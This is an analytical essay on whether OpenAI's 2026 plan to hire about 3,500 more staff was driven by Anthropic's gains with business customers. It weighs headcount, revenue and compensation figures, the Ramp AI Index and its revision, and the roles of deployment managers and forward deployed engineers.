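The case for continuity rests on what OpenAI's leaders said about business customers in the days after the memo. On 8 December, a week later, Altman told a lunch for editors and news executives in New York that selling to businesses would be a major priority in 2026. Citing people who knew what was said, Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *Enterprise Will Be a Top OpenAI Priority In 2026* that Altman saw this as a problem of applications rather than of training models. OpenAI needed better products for companies and intended to develop them quickly. That would be a reason to hire product staff and engineers, two of the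 groups in the FT's list.

Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, was more specific the next day. He said OpenAI had ChatGPT for employees and an API for developers but lacked tools in between that employees could direct themselves and that had deep access to a company's systems. *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that can draw on a company's own code. That is close to the market in which Claude Code was doing so well. OpenAI's leaders had therefore identified the gap before Anthropic's revenue took off in early 2026.

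In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview recorded on 16 December, Altman said that OpenAI had always meant to win consumers first, partly because people who knew ChatGPT from home would want it at work. On that view, defending ChatGPT against Gemini also helped OpenAI sell to companies. The delayed agents that the reports identify were for shopping and health, so the delays contradict this view less than they seem to. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the memo held back agents less than it did advertising and e-commerce.

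The December statements suggest that OpenAI's interest in business customers began before March, but they don't show that the code red was the first stage of the hiring plan. Altman already wanted more business customers in December and still expected to slow hiring in January, so neither that ambition nor the fear of Google had yet led to a public commitment to a much larger workforce. Most likely, OpenAI had two priorities in December, ChatGPT and business sales, and Anthropic's growth moved business sales ahead of ChatGPT.

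Kahn and colleagues put OpenAI's workforce at 3,200 in mid-December, which complicates even this account. If that figure and the FT's 4,500 were both current when they appeared, OpenAI added about 1,300 people in 94 days, or nearly 14 a day, slightly faster than the March plan required. The December figure may have been out of date. But if it was current, OpenAI was already growing at the planned rate during the code red, before Simo's March warning about Anthropic.

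## The case that OpenAI would have hired on this scale anyway

OpenAI had been growing quickly for three years when the FT reported its plan to reach about 8,000 employees. If it was already heading for that number, the target would have made sense without any rival. The headcount figures partly support this argument. At its recent pace of growth, OpenAI would have ended 2026 with between 6,100 and 7,300 employees. That growth would account for roughly half to four-fifths of the planned increase, so something else has to explain the rest.

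### Headcount from 2022 to March 2026

OpenAI doesn't publish regular headcounts, so its past figures come from executives, reporters and a former employee. *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (Albergotti and Matsakis, 2023) reported Altman's figure of 375 employees in January 2023, which apparently left out about 1,000 contractors. OpenAI had 770 employees that November, when almost all of them threatened to quit because the board had fired Altman, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023).

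OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees by September 2024, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024). Four-fifths of them had joined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That leaves about 340 who joined earlier, which is consistent with Altman's figure of 375 and is the closest available figure for 2022.

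Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025, recalled that the company had grown from about 1,000 people to 3,000 in roughly a year, according to *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025). The starting figure, from May 2024, is too round to give a useful growth rate over a few months, but the other counts are far enough apart to compare.

| Date | Employees | Source | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly rate | Net gain per day |
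|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 375 | Albergotti and Matsakis | | |
| November 2023 | 770 | The Irish Times | 140% | 1.3 |
| September 2024 | 1,700 | The Star | 170% | 3.2 |
| June 2025 | 3,000 | Shibu | 100% | 4.4 |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | Tetley | 70% | 5.6 |
| December 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | Tetley | 110% | 12.3 |

The planned 78% increase covers only nine months, so comparing it directly with yearly figures understates it. The equivalent yearly rate is about 110%. OpenAI's percentage growth had been slowing since 2024, as usually happens when a company gets bigger, and the plan would have reversed that. It would also have more than doubled the number of people OpenAI was adding each day.

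The change in growth rate looks smaller when measured by calendar year. If headcount grew steadily between the dated counts, OpenAI would have had about 2,100 employees at the end of 2024 and 4,000 at the end of 2025, an increase of almost 90%. Growing from 4,000 to 8,000 in 2026 would be an increase of 100%.

The case is weakest for the winter of 2025–26. Kahn and colleagues' count of 3,200 employees in mid-December would mean that OpenAI had barely grown since June and then began growing much faster, but that count was probably out of date. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted as Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, put the workforce at roughly 4,000 when it reported pay data that OpenAI had shown investors. Steady growth from June to March would also have brought the workforce to roughly 4,000 at New Year.

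Three reasonable projections start from OpenAI's headcount of 4,500. If the company had kept adding 5.6 people a day, it would have reached about 6,100 by the end of the year. If it had kept growing at the percentage rate of the previous nine months, it would have reached 6,900, and at the faster percentage rate for 2025 as a whole, 7,300. The plan therefore called for about 700 to 1,900 more people than past growth would predict.

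Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026), by contrast, estimates growth of 51% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, with no slowdown. But its estimate for 2025 is 7,450 employees, nearly twice the reported number, so it probably covers a different group of people.

### Revenue and the February funding round

OpenAI's revenue had grown much faster than its workforce. Audited accounts seen by Zitron and described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company's internal target for 2025 had been only $10 billion. A company that beats its revenue target by 30% can easily end up short of staff.

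Annualised revenue kept growing in 2026, by about 8% a month in January and February, while the hiring plan required the workforce to grow by a little over 6% a month. If revenue had kept up that pace, revenue per employee would have been higher in December than in March, even with 3,500 more employees. This is the best argument that OpenAI would have hired on this scale without a rival.

OpenAI had also sharply increased its sales and marketing spending before Anthropic's sales took off in early 2026. Zitron puts this spending at $1.11 billion in 2024 and $5.73 billion in 2025, though some of the increase was probably share awards. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) cites accounts showing that turnover at OpenAI's British subsidiary rose from £79.2 million to £293 million, which the subsidiary attributed to the expansion of its sales, marketing and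 research work. French-Owen, quoted in *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025), had already described OpenAI as wanting to sell to governments and enterprises.

In the funding round of 27 February, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. The $110 billion total accounts for the difference between the $730 billion and $840 billion valuations.

*OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives, said the money would support OpenAI's push to secure computing power and talent. OpenAI said that meeting demand required "compute, distribution, and capital" and didn't mention hiring. Amazon would pay $15 billion of its $50 billion first, and the rest only when OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI also agreed to spend a further $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years,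 an average of $12.5 billion a year.

### What 3,500 more employees would cost

OpenAI pays its staff largely in shares. The awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 and came to 46.2% of revenue, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). The two figures agree, since 46.2% of the $13.07 billion in revenue is about $6 billion, or $1.5 million each for 4,000 people. They are also consistent with the $2.5 billion that Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* gives for the first half of the year, when the workforce was smaller.

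Cash pay is harder to estimate. Fore reports that salaries for many roles start at over $200,000. If salaries average $300,000, and payroll taxes, benefits and equipment add a quarter to that, each new employee would cost $375,000 a year in cash, or about $1.3 billion a year for 3,500 people.

According to its accounts, the British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each. Share awards made up £168 million of this, and without them the average falls to about £820,000. Some of the London staff must have been extremely well paid, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of a new salesperson, but it gives an upper estimate.

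| Assumption | Cash per person | Shares per person | Yearly cost of 3,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff get a third of the average share award | $375,000 | $500,000 | $3.1 billion |
| New staff get the average share award | $375,000 | $1.5 million | $6.6 billion |
| New staff cost as much as UK staff did in 2025, at $1.30 to the pound | $1.1 million | $2.0 million | $10.7 billion |

The first estimate is probably closest because the plan included many sales jobs. Researchers pull the average award up, and new sales staff are unlikely to get the same terms. Fore quotes a venture capitalist who put typical grants for research scientists at well-funded startups at $2 million to $4 million. OpenAI was also using shares to stop Meta from poaching its staff, and in August 2025 it gave one-off bonuses to selected researchers and engineers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record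 With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

Share awards count as a cost in the accounts, but OpenAI doesn't pay them in cash. This is one reason reports of its 2025 losses differ so much. The accounts show a net loss of $38.5 billion, while the FT arrived at about $8 billion by excluding share awards, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Existing shareholders bear the cost of the awards, because each ends up owning a slightly smaller part of the company. The middle estimate of $5.25 billion in new awards a year would be only 0.6% of an $840 billion company.

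OpenAI could afford the plan. The $1.3 billion in cash is less than a tenth of the $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft that OpenAI's 2025 accounts record, mostly for research and running OpenAI's products. If the new staff joined at an even pace, only about $0.5 billion of the $1.3 billion would fall in 2026.

The February funding round doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted 3,500 people instead of 1,500. According to Zitron, the company ended 2025 with almost $25 billion in cash, so it could have paid 3,500 more salaries without raising anything. The new money did make the plan easier to afford, especially given what OpenAI had promised to spend on computing.

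OpenAI's forecasts are better evidence that it would have hired on this scale anyway. Documents for investors showed share-based pay rising by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to Particle.news. That would pay for 2,000 extra employees a year at the average award, or 3,500 at about $860,000 each. The documents apparently gave the 2025 figures as projections, so OpenAI probably wrote them before the year ended, and before Anthropic's surge. They are the closest thing to an earlier hiring plan, but still weak evidence of one, because the increase might reflect bigger awards to existing staff, and the figure comes from an aggregator's summary of the Journal's article.

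### Altman's January promise to hire more slowly

The best evidence against this view is Altman's promise, at a livestreamed town hall on 26 January, to slow OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* (Gairola, 2026) reports that he was answering a question about whether AI had changed how OpenAI hired and interviewed people. Several outlets quote the same words from the stream, so there is no real doubt that he made the promise.

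Altman explained that he didn't want OpenAI to hire "super aggressively", discover that AI could do much of the work and then have to tell people it no longer needed them. Futurism quotes him as saying that the right approach was to "hire more slowly but keep hiring".

The FT's story appeared 54 days after Altman spoke. If OpenAI had 4,000 employees at New Year, it was adding about six a day when he spoke. The plan would have doubled that number and also raised the percentage growth rate, so it is hard to see the plan as a slowdown.

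OpenAI's job adverts showed little sign of a slowdown in the weeks after the town hall. On 18 February Fore reported more than 450 open roles in the United States and wrote that the company's growth wasn't slowing. The adverts are weaker evidence than they seem, because 450 openings are about two and a half months of hiring at six people a day, and Altman had said that OpenAI would keep hiring.

He may have been talking about the next few years, or about a policy that OpenAI had not yet turned into budgets. The extra office space suggests that somebody at the company was preparing for a larger workforce early in the year. Money may also have been the real reason for caution in January, as Futurism assumed when it linked the promise to OpenAI's heavy losses. In that case, the February funding round could explain the change of mind even if competition from Anthropic played no part.

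The last explanation doesn't address the reason Altman gave, which was that AI would let OpenAI do more with fewer people. Raising $110 billion from investors has no bearing on whether that is true. He would have had to change his mind if OpenAI had more work than its staff could handle, even with AI tools. Winning and keeping business customers could have created that work. Some of it would have come from OpenAI's own growth, but OpenAI was already growing quickly in January. Anthropic's sales changed more between the town hall and the FT's story, having roughly doubled since New Year.

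This makes competition a more likely cause of the change in January's policy than money. But OpenAI would probably have added well over a thousand people by December even without that change, so this doesn't show that competition caused the whole increase.

### Why a company that sells AI needs more people

Commentators saw an irony in the plan. Futurism said that, if confirmed, it could be a "striking counterpoint" to the idea that AI has freed companies from relying on human staff. Semafor contrasted it with a weak American job market in which companies often blamed AI for layoffs and hiring freezes. The criticism has some force, since Altman had made the same argument about OpenAI's need for staff. He had also told the town hall that companies slow to adopt AI would lose to competitors, according to IT Brief UK.

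People usually reply that the spread of AI creates work for those who know how to use it. Semafor quotes researchers at the bank Goldman Sachs, who predicted "an increase in demand for workers with AI knowledge and associated skills". Their forecast covers the whole economy, so it is little evidence of OpenAI's own needs. But the reply is consistent with OpenAI wanting specialists to help its customers use its products.

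A company can also need fewer people for each task and still hire more people overall. OpenAI's revenue per employee rose from about $2.5 million in 2024 to about $4.4 million in 2025, using average headcounts estimated from the dated figures. It still hired nearly 1,900 people in 2025 because its total revenue grew faster than its revenue per employee. Revenue per employee is a crude measure of how much work AI saves, since OpenAI's sales also depend on its prices and its supply of computing power, but the figures do show that a company can keep hiring while becoming much less labour-intensive.

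Altman's own worry is harder to answer, because if he still expected AI to take over much of his employees' work, hiring 3,500 people in nine months was exactly the risk he had warned about. Ordinary departures would reduce that risk. After about 13 months, French-Owen was among the 30% of staff with the longest service, which suggests that at least a tenth of the original 1,000 had left. At that rate, a company of 8,000 would lose around 700 or 800 people a year and could shrink without layoffs by not replacing them. Even so, OpenAI had more reason to take the risk if it feared losing customers in 2026 than if it was only keeping up with its own growth.

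## Was OpenAI losing business customers to Anthropic?

By March 2026, most American businesses paying for AI for the first time were choosing Anthropic, at least among clients of the payments company Ramp. OpenAI still had more business customers in total, and most of the companies paying Anthropic were also paying OpenAI. OpenAI was clearly losing new customers to Anthropic, but the evidence that it was losing existing ones is much weaker, and Ramp later revised the data behind it.

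### How the Ramp AI Index works

Ramp provides businesses with company cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its clients buy. Each month its economists publish the Ramp AI Index, the share of its US clients that pay for AI, with separate figures for each provider. The index used data on more than 30,000 businesses at its launch (Ramp, 2025), over 50,000 by the time of the FT's story, and more than 85,000 now (Ramp, 2026).

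Ramp's software reads the receipts and bills that clients upload and identifies AI purchases from the seller's name and the items listed. A business counts as an OpenAI customer in any month it paid OpenAI anything by card, invoice or bank transfer. If it also paid Anthropic that month, it counts as a customer of both, so the providers' shares don't add up to the share of businesses paying for any AI, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis explains in the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

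The index does not measure how much each business pays, as The Decoder (2026) also noted, so a dentist's office with one subscription counts as much as a bank spending millions. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, estimated in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could therefore lose many small customers with little effect on its revenue.

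Ramp's data also exclude free tools and subscriptions that employees buy with their own money. This particularly affects Google, which includes Gemini in its Workspace office software. Ramp put Google's share at 4.7% in February 2026 but has repeatedly warned that its figures probably miss many users, so the index is almost useless for testing whether OpenAI was losing business customers to Google. Reporters in March had a striking number for Anthropic and nothing similar for Google, which may be one reason so many of them named Anthropic as the rival.

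### The two companies' shares since 2025

OpenAI began far ahead, with about 32% of Ramp's clients paying it in April 2025 and fewer than 8% paying Anthropic, according to VentureBeat (2026). Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025) reported that OpenAI gained 1.5 percentage points in August, when it released GPT-5. Its share reached a record 36.8% in December, the month of the code red. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* found that both OpenAI's subscriptions and its sales to developers had grown. The code red was therefore not a response to a fall in the number of businesses paying OpenAI.

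Anthropic more than doubled its share between April and December 2025 without any visible harm to OpenAI. It then grew faster, gaining 2.8 points in January, 4.9 in February and 6.3 in March. The March gain came despite the Pentagon designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that the designation had not put businesses off, so it probably did little to help OpenAI.

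In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Version of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 32% | under 8% | original |
| July 2025 | 35.1% | 11.1% | original |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | original |
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% | original |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | original |
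| February 2026 | 34.4% | 24.4% | original |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% | original |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | original |
| April 2026 | 39.6% | 38.5% | revised |
| May 2026 | 39.5% | 41.0% | revised |
| July 2026 | about 40% | almost 44% | revised |
| August 2026 | 39.5% | 43.5% | revised |
| September 2026 | 40.6% | 43.8% | revised |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | revised |

The July 2025 figures come from Kharazian's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025), the October 2025 figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the January figures from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). OpenAI's February figure is its January share minus the 1.5-point fall that Ramp reported at the time.

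The jump between the two April rows is the result of a new method. Ramp changed how it tracked payments when it published the May figures, saying that it wanted to capture business spending on the two companies better. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives each company's share for May and the change since April, and subtracting one from the other produces the revised April figures in the table. On these figures OpenAI was still 1.1 points ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it a month later than the headlines had said. (The same article describes Anthropic as "remaining the leader", which fits only the original April figures.)

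The revision raised OpenAI's April share by 7.3 points and Anthropic's by 4.1. The larger sample, which had grown to more than 70,000 businesses, may account for some of this. But the most likely explanation is that the original method missed customers of both companies, and more of OpenAI's than Anthropic's.

That casts doubt on OpenAI's apparent decline in the spring. The original index showed it losing 4.5 points between December and April, including 2.9 in April alone. In February Ramp had estimated that about 4% of each company's business customers cancelled every month. For OpenAI to fall from 35.2% to 32.3% in a month, at least 8% of its customers would have had to stop paying, even if it had won no new ones. Either cancellations doubled or the index had stopped capturing some payments. The FRED Blog article, written in October after the revision, describes OpenAI's share as having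 levelled off since late 2025. A fall of 4.5 points doesn't fit that description, so much of the decline was probably measurement error.

The February figure was also unreliable. In March, Ramp said OpenAI's 1.5-point fall was the largest for any AI company in a single month. In April, it put the February gap between OpenAI and Anthropic at 11 points, which implies that OpenAI was at about 35.4% and had fallen by only about half a point. The FT published its story between those two articles.

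In late August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic, and that Kharazian linked this to the appeal of its latest products to developers. But OpenAI's recovery in customer numbers was small. Its share rose by 1.1 percentage points between May and October, while Anthropic's rose by 3.8. OpenAI gained more than Anthropic in September but less in October.

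Spending fluctuated more than customer numbers did. Ramp has a separate tool that tracks what some clients spend on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill developers. In the week ending 25 September, OpenAI received 44.2% of this spending and Anthropic 51.3%. Four weeks later, OpenAI's share was 35.1% and Anthropic's was 60.5%. That late October week was probably unusual, because in Kharazian's figures for the whole month, token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

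### What Ramp said about first-time buyers

The FT's story relied on a different Ramp statistic, which covers only businesses paying for AI for the first time. Ramp's March edition, *How did Anthropic do it?*, used February data and reported that Anthropic won about 70% of "head-to-head matchups" with OpenAI among these buyers. Those choosing between the two companies therefore picked Anthropic by a ratio of about 2.3 to 1.

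Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) also used Ramp's customer data. On 18 March it reported that Anthropic had over 73% of first-time buyers' spending, a lead of 2.7 to 1 over OpenAI. Ramp was counting buyers, not spending, but the Axios figure was probably the same measure with a few more weeks of data. Axios said the two companies were evenly split ten weeks earlier, around 7 January, and a chart of first-time buyers in Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in early January.

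Three days after Axios's report, the FT wrote that businesses were choosing Anthropic at three times OpenAI's rate. TechSpot says the comparison covers first-time buyers among more than 50,000 Ramp customers, and Digital Today also says it compares the shares choosing each company. A 73% share for Anthropic would be 2.7 times OpenAI's, which rounds to three, while a 70% share would be only 2.3 times. The FT was therefore probably using numbers from mid-March rather than the 70% that Ramp had published.

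Other outlets misreported the claim. Engadget understated Anthropic's lead by writing that first-time buyers were "70 percent more likely" to choose it. That would mean 1.7 buyers for Anthropic for every one for OpenAI, or a 63% share. A company that wins 70% of the contests is 133% more likely to be chosen than its rival. Futurism exaggerated the lead by applying the three-to-one ratio to business customers in general.

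OpenAI could lose most first-time buyers to Anthropic and still have more customers, because so few businesses were buying AI for the first time. Out of every 10,000 Ramp clients in January, 3,590 paid OpenAI and 1,950 paid Anthropic. The number paying for any AI rose by 80 in February, to 4,760. If those 80 were the only first-time buyers and split 70:30 in Anthropic's favor, Anthropic gained 56 customers and OpenAI gained 24. OpenAI's lead of 1,640 would have shrunk by 32, and at that pace Anthropic would have needed more than four years to catch up.

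Anthropic gained 490 customers per 10,000 clients in February alone, so most of them must not have been first-time buyers. There were more than 80 first-time buyers, since some replaced businesses that stopped paying for AI. If 4% of AI-paying businesses stopped that month, matching the cancellation rate at each company, there would have been about 270 first-time buyers, and Anthropic would have won about 190 of them. Even on that generous assumption, about 60% of its growth would have come from businesses that were already paying for AI.

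First-time buyers still mattered to OpenAI because it had to replace the customers who cancelled. If 4% of its customers cancelled each month, it would lose about 140 per 10,000 Ramp clients, and winning 30% of 270 first-time buyers would replace only about 80 of them. In early December, when OpenAI was winning 60% of first-time buyers according to Axios, 270 such buyers would have been enough to more than cover the loss. OpenAI could therefore keep its lead for months and still have good reason to worry about it.

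### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson told the FT that it was "insane" to derive enterprise market share from Ramp's card data. In a fuller quote in PYMNTS, the spokesperson compared this to estimating the world's lemon sales from a child's lemonade stand. "Large enterprise clients do not pay for multimillion dollar contracts with a credit card," the spokesperson said, adding that they probably didn't use Ramp at all. OpenAI repeated the point about cards in May, when Ramp's data first showed Anthropic ahead, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*.

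The index counts invoices as well as credit card payments, and so does the spring report with the chart of first-time buyers, so the point about credit cards is mostly wrong. The confusion is understandable, since both PYMNTS and Semafor described the figures as credit card data. Ramp says that invoices make up most of the value of the payments it handles, that its clients include Stripe, Shopify and Visa, and that software startups are less than a tenth of its active customers.

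But most of those invoices are presumably for things other than AI, so they don't show that Ramp sees many multimillion-dollar AI contracts. Ramp's rule for counting customers also suits monthly subscriptions better than big contracts. Under a literal reading of the rule, a company that pays for a year in advance counts as a customer in only one month of that year.

OpenAI was more convincing when it said that its largest clients probably don't use Ramp. Ramp's "large" category starts at 100 employees, so a good result there may not hold for multinationals. Kitson notes that the data leave out big corporations that manage their expenses through other systems, such as American Express. The index also covers only American businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic both sell worldwide. The May revision, which was meant to capture business spending better, added more customers to OpenAI's total than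 to Anthropic's. OpenAI was therefore at least partly right that Ramp had been missing its business customers, even if it gave the wrong reason.

Ramp's clients are also unusually keen on AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's September figure of 55.9% with a US Census Bureau survey from the spring, which found that only 19.8% of businesses used AI. The dates and questions differ, but the Census figure includes free tools, which should make it higher than Ramp's.

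These figures probably overstate Anthropic's position against OpenAI, because the sample has too many early adopters, the group among whom Anthropic was strongest. In March, OpenAI led overall, but Anthropic was already ahead among businesses with venture capital backing, by 66% to 59%. Anthropic also led in software and other information businesses, in finance and in professional services. OpenAI led in every other sector.

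None of this explains the change over time very well. Ramp also had too few multinationals among its clients in December, when OpenAI was winning most first-time buyers, and its mix of clients can't have changed enough by mid-March to raise Anthropic's share from 40% to 73%. First-time buyers did shift toward Anthropic among the kinds of American business that use Ramp, and Simo's warning to staff in March suggests that OpenAI's executives thought so too. The shortage of multinationals is a stronger objection to the FT's wider suggestion that OpenAI was falling behind with businesses everywhere, which Ramp's data can't establish.

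### Other measures of the business market

By March, Anthropic was probably already ahead of OpenAI in business revenue, which covers large and foreign customers as well as small American ones. That summer, Anthropic told investors that 6,000 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year, according to an FT report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

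Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates what companies spend on AI models through APIs. It is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the results. In November, the firm's *2026* (2026) estimated Anthropic's share of this spending at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

Menlo, an Anthropic investor, has little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's progress, so its estimate of OpenAI's gain is more believable than its estimate of the size of Anthropic's lead. Menlo also estimated that total business spending on using AI had grown more than fivefold in the year, so a larger share meant much more money. The yearly comparison could hide a bad spring followed by a good summer, and API spending leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, which are a large part of what OpenAI sells to companies. Still, by Menlo's figures, both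 companies were taking business from Google and other suppliers, so Google is an unlikely explanation for any trouble OpenAI was having with business customers.

A third measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. daily.dev (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article from May, reported that OpenAI had last ranked above Anthropic there in December 2025. Ramp's first-time buyers turned towards Anthropic within weeks of that. OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so they are likely to switch sooner than a corporation with a yearly contract. Their behaviour is decent evidence of when developers' opinions shifted, but not of what large companies were buying.

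### Customers who pay both companies

In February, Ramp concluded in *Anthropic's breakout month* that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding a second supplier. About 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI. The two companies' cancellation rates were nearly identical, whereas OpenAI's should have been higher if businesses had been leaving it for Anthropic.

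Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reversed the overlap when it reported that 79% of OpenAI's users also paid for Anthropic. The correct figure was about 43%. A figure of 79% is impossible on Ramp's numbers because it would have meant that 28% of all Ramp clients paid for both, when only 19.5% were paying Anthropic at all.

By May, 52% of the businesses that used OpenAI or Anthropic used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

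| Share of Ramp's clients | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay OpenAI but not Anthropic | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| Pay both | 15.4% | 22.8% |
| Pay Anthropic but not OpenAI | 4.1% | 11.6% |

The share of businesses paying OpenAI and not Anthropic fell by more than half in three months, while OpenAI's total share fell by only 3.6 points, or less if the revised data are right. These are net changes, so we can't tell from them what any particular business did. The original index also missed some of OpenAI's customers, so some businesses in the bottom row may have been paying both. But the main change is too large to be an error of that kind. Most of OpenAI's business customers had been paying OpenAI but not Anthropic, and by April most were paying both.

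The same Ramp article reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another AI supplier. About two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI, however, so at most 34% could have left it, and some of that 34% had never been OpenAI customers. The 43% must therefore include businesses that came from other suppliers or kept paying their old one.

Many businesses still pay both companies. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's clients paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp. Executives at several Fortune 500 companies had told Axios in March that they didn't want to settle on one model while the technology was changing so fast. A company that pays both can move most of its budget from one to the other and still count as a customer of each in Ramp's index.

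## What the new staff were meant to do for business customers

OpenAI planned to hire some people to train customers' employees or build software inside customers' companies, which fits the view that it was trying to catch up with Anthropic. But in August 2026, only about a fifth of its job openings were in sales, support and similar work with customers. OpenAI also shared that work with consulting firms and a separate company it controls.

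### Technical ambassadors and forward deployed engineers

OpenAI's own adverts describe two jobs that could fit the FT's "technical ambassadorship" role, one mostly teaching and the other mostly engineering.

The teaching job, which OpenAI advertises as *AI Deployment Manager*, is the closer match. The manager's work begins after a customer has signed up, and includes running workshops, hackathons and briefings on Codex, agents and the API for everyone from programmers to senior executives. The pay is $197,000 to $278,000 a year plus shares. The team's stated aims include helping to "make OpenAI indispensable to how organizations work". That is an ambitious goal because so many of OpenAI's customers also pay Anthropic.

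A forward deployed engineer builds software inside the customer's organisation. According to *Forward Deployed Engineer*, OpenAI's advert for a post in Seoul, the engineer runs the whole project, from deciding what to build to getting it into everyday use. OpenAI sends these engineers to its "most strategic customers" and expects them to spend half their time travelling.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, popularized this way of working. Until 2016 it had more forward deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Unlike most consultants, these engineers also spend time with their own company's product teams, so one customer's problem can lead to a better product for all customers.

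OpenAI set up its forward deployed engineering team in early 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Code and well before Claude Code was a commercial success, so it didn't create the role in response to that success. The team grew from two people to about 140 by August 2026, according to *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), which draws on an interview with the team's head, Colin Jarvis.

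### From choosing a task to handing over

The best-documented example comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank. Its staff had spent months building an AI tool to analyse credit risk before an OpenAI engineer helped them raise its accuracy from under 60% to 80%, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！*, Zhao Ying's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. BBVA has invested in OpenAI's deployment business, so it has a reason to praise the work.

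A project usually starts with choosing a task. OpenAI (2026) describes a short study of where AI would be most valuable, after which the customer's managers and staff help pick a few tasks. This takes a lot of conversation. On a project in Japan, where OpenAI is helping a company replace old software, an engineer might spend a whole day learning what matters to the payments team. A project can go wrong at this stage if the team picks something that looks good in a demonstration but saves little money.

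The engineers then connect the model to the customer's data and software. A credit tool, for example, might need loan records and the bank's lending rules, and it has to enforce limits on which employees can see which records. Every bank stores this information differently, so someone has to write the connections and get the security staff to approve them. The permissions have to give the model the facts it needs without letting it show confidential records to the wrong people.

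The BBVA engineer seems to have helped most with testing on real cases. The engineer suggested a new design in which some AI agents check the work of others. The tool's error rate fell by at least half, but it was still only 80% accurate, so the bank would want people to check its answers before lending money. In Japan, the engineers write tests based on what the payments team tells them. They found that one model kept making simple mistakes. Jarvis said that engineers report such problems to OpenAI's researchers as precisely as they can, for example as trouble translating programs from COBOL, an old programming language, into Java.

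The customer's employees also have to learn to use the tool, and the deployment manager's job is to help them. Even an accurate tool earns OpenAI little if they go back to their old way of working, at least where OpenAI charges by use.

Finally, the engineers hand the system over and leave. Jarvis wants them to make themselves unnecessary, and says a customer who needs them back for the same problem usually didn't get a full solution. Zhao reports that projects last months to years, with teams of one to five engineers. A handover can fail if none of the customer's staff can maintain the system once its data or the underlying model changes.

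Each of these steps requires skilled people, whom a customer may not have. This is the best reason to think that selling AI to large companies takes more staff than selling ChatGPT to individuals.

### Frontier and the consulting firms

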